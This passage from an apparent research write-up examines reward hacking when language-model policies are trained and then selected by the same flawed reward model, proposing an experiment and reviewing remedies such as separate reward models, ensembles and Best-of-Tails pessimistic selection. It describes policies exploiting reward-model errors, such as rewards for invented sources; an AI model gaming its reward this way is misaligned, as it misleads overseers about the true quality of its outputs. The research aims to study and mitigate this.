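Calibration could still reduce reward hacking during training by limiting how far one response's reward can exceed the others'. With a raw reward and β = 1, a response that scores 10 points above all others gets more than 22,000 times their weight relative to the reference policy. On the calibrated scale, it gets only slightly more weight than the response ranked just below it. But e^(10u) stretches the top of the scale again, which removes some of that protection. The phrase test can't show how much, because it evaluated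 reward models and didn't train a policy on them.

### Has anyone tested the combination?

None of these papers trains a policy for selection by a reward model known to be flawed, selects with that same model, and judges the result with a better one. The closest evidence is mixed. InfAlign's judge was trained on the same preference data as the training reward, and the best verifier-based method of Chow and colleagues also used the true reward.

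One could test this directly by training policies with the identity and e^(10u) to the same KL divergence, then picking the best of N responses with either the training reward model or a separate one. If the reasoning above is right, e^(10u) should lose more of its advantage when the same reward model is used for both training and selection, and the drop should grow with N.

### Which remedies are available?

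The simplest remedy is to use different reward models for training and selection. This works only if their errors differ, which is less likely when both models are trained on the same comparisons. Balashankar and colleagues mention training on non-overlapping parts of the data, which should make the errors less similar. They say InfAlign could easily incorporate such measures.

Combining several reward models into an ensemble has the same limitation. Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it. If every model in the ensemble overrates invented sources, the averaged score will too.

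Pessimistic selection needs no second model, but it gives up some of the benefit when the reward model is right. Hsu and colleagues therefore adjust the degree of pessimism for each prompt. Their method, Best-of-Tails, estimates how the reward model's scores are distributed near the maximum. If high scores are rare, it behaves more like best-of-N, and if many responses score near the maximum, it selects more pessimistically. They report better results than fixed methods on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and human preferences.

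Training for selection would make this method more cautious, because many more of the policy's responses would score near the maximum. A developer who combined the two would train the policy to produce top-scoring responses and then discount their scores. That may be sensible if the reward model is unreliable near the maximum score, but a milder transformation would address the same problem during training.
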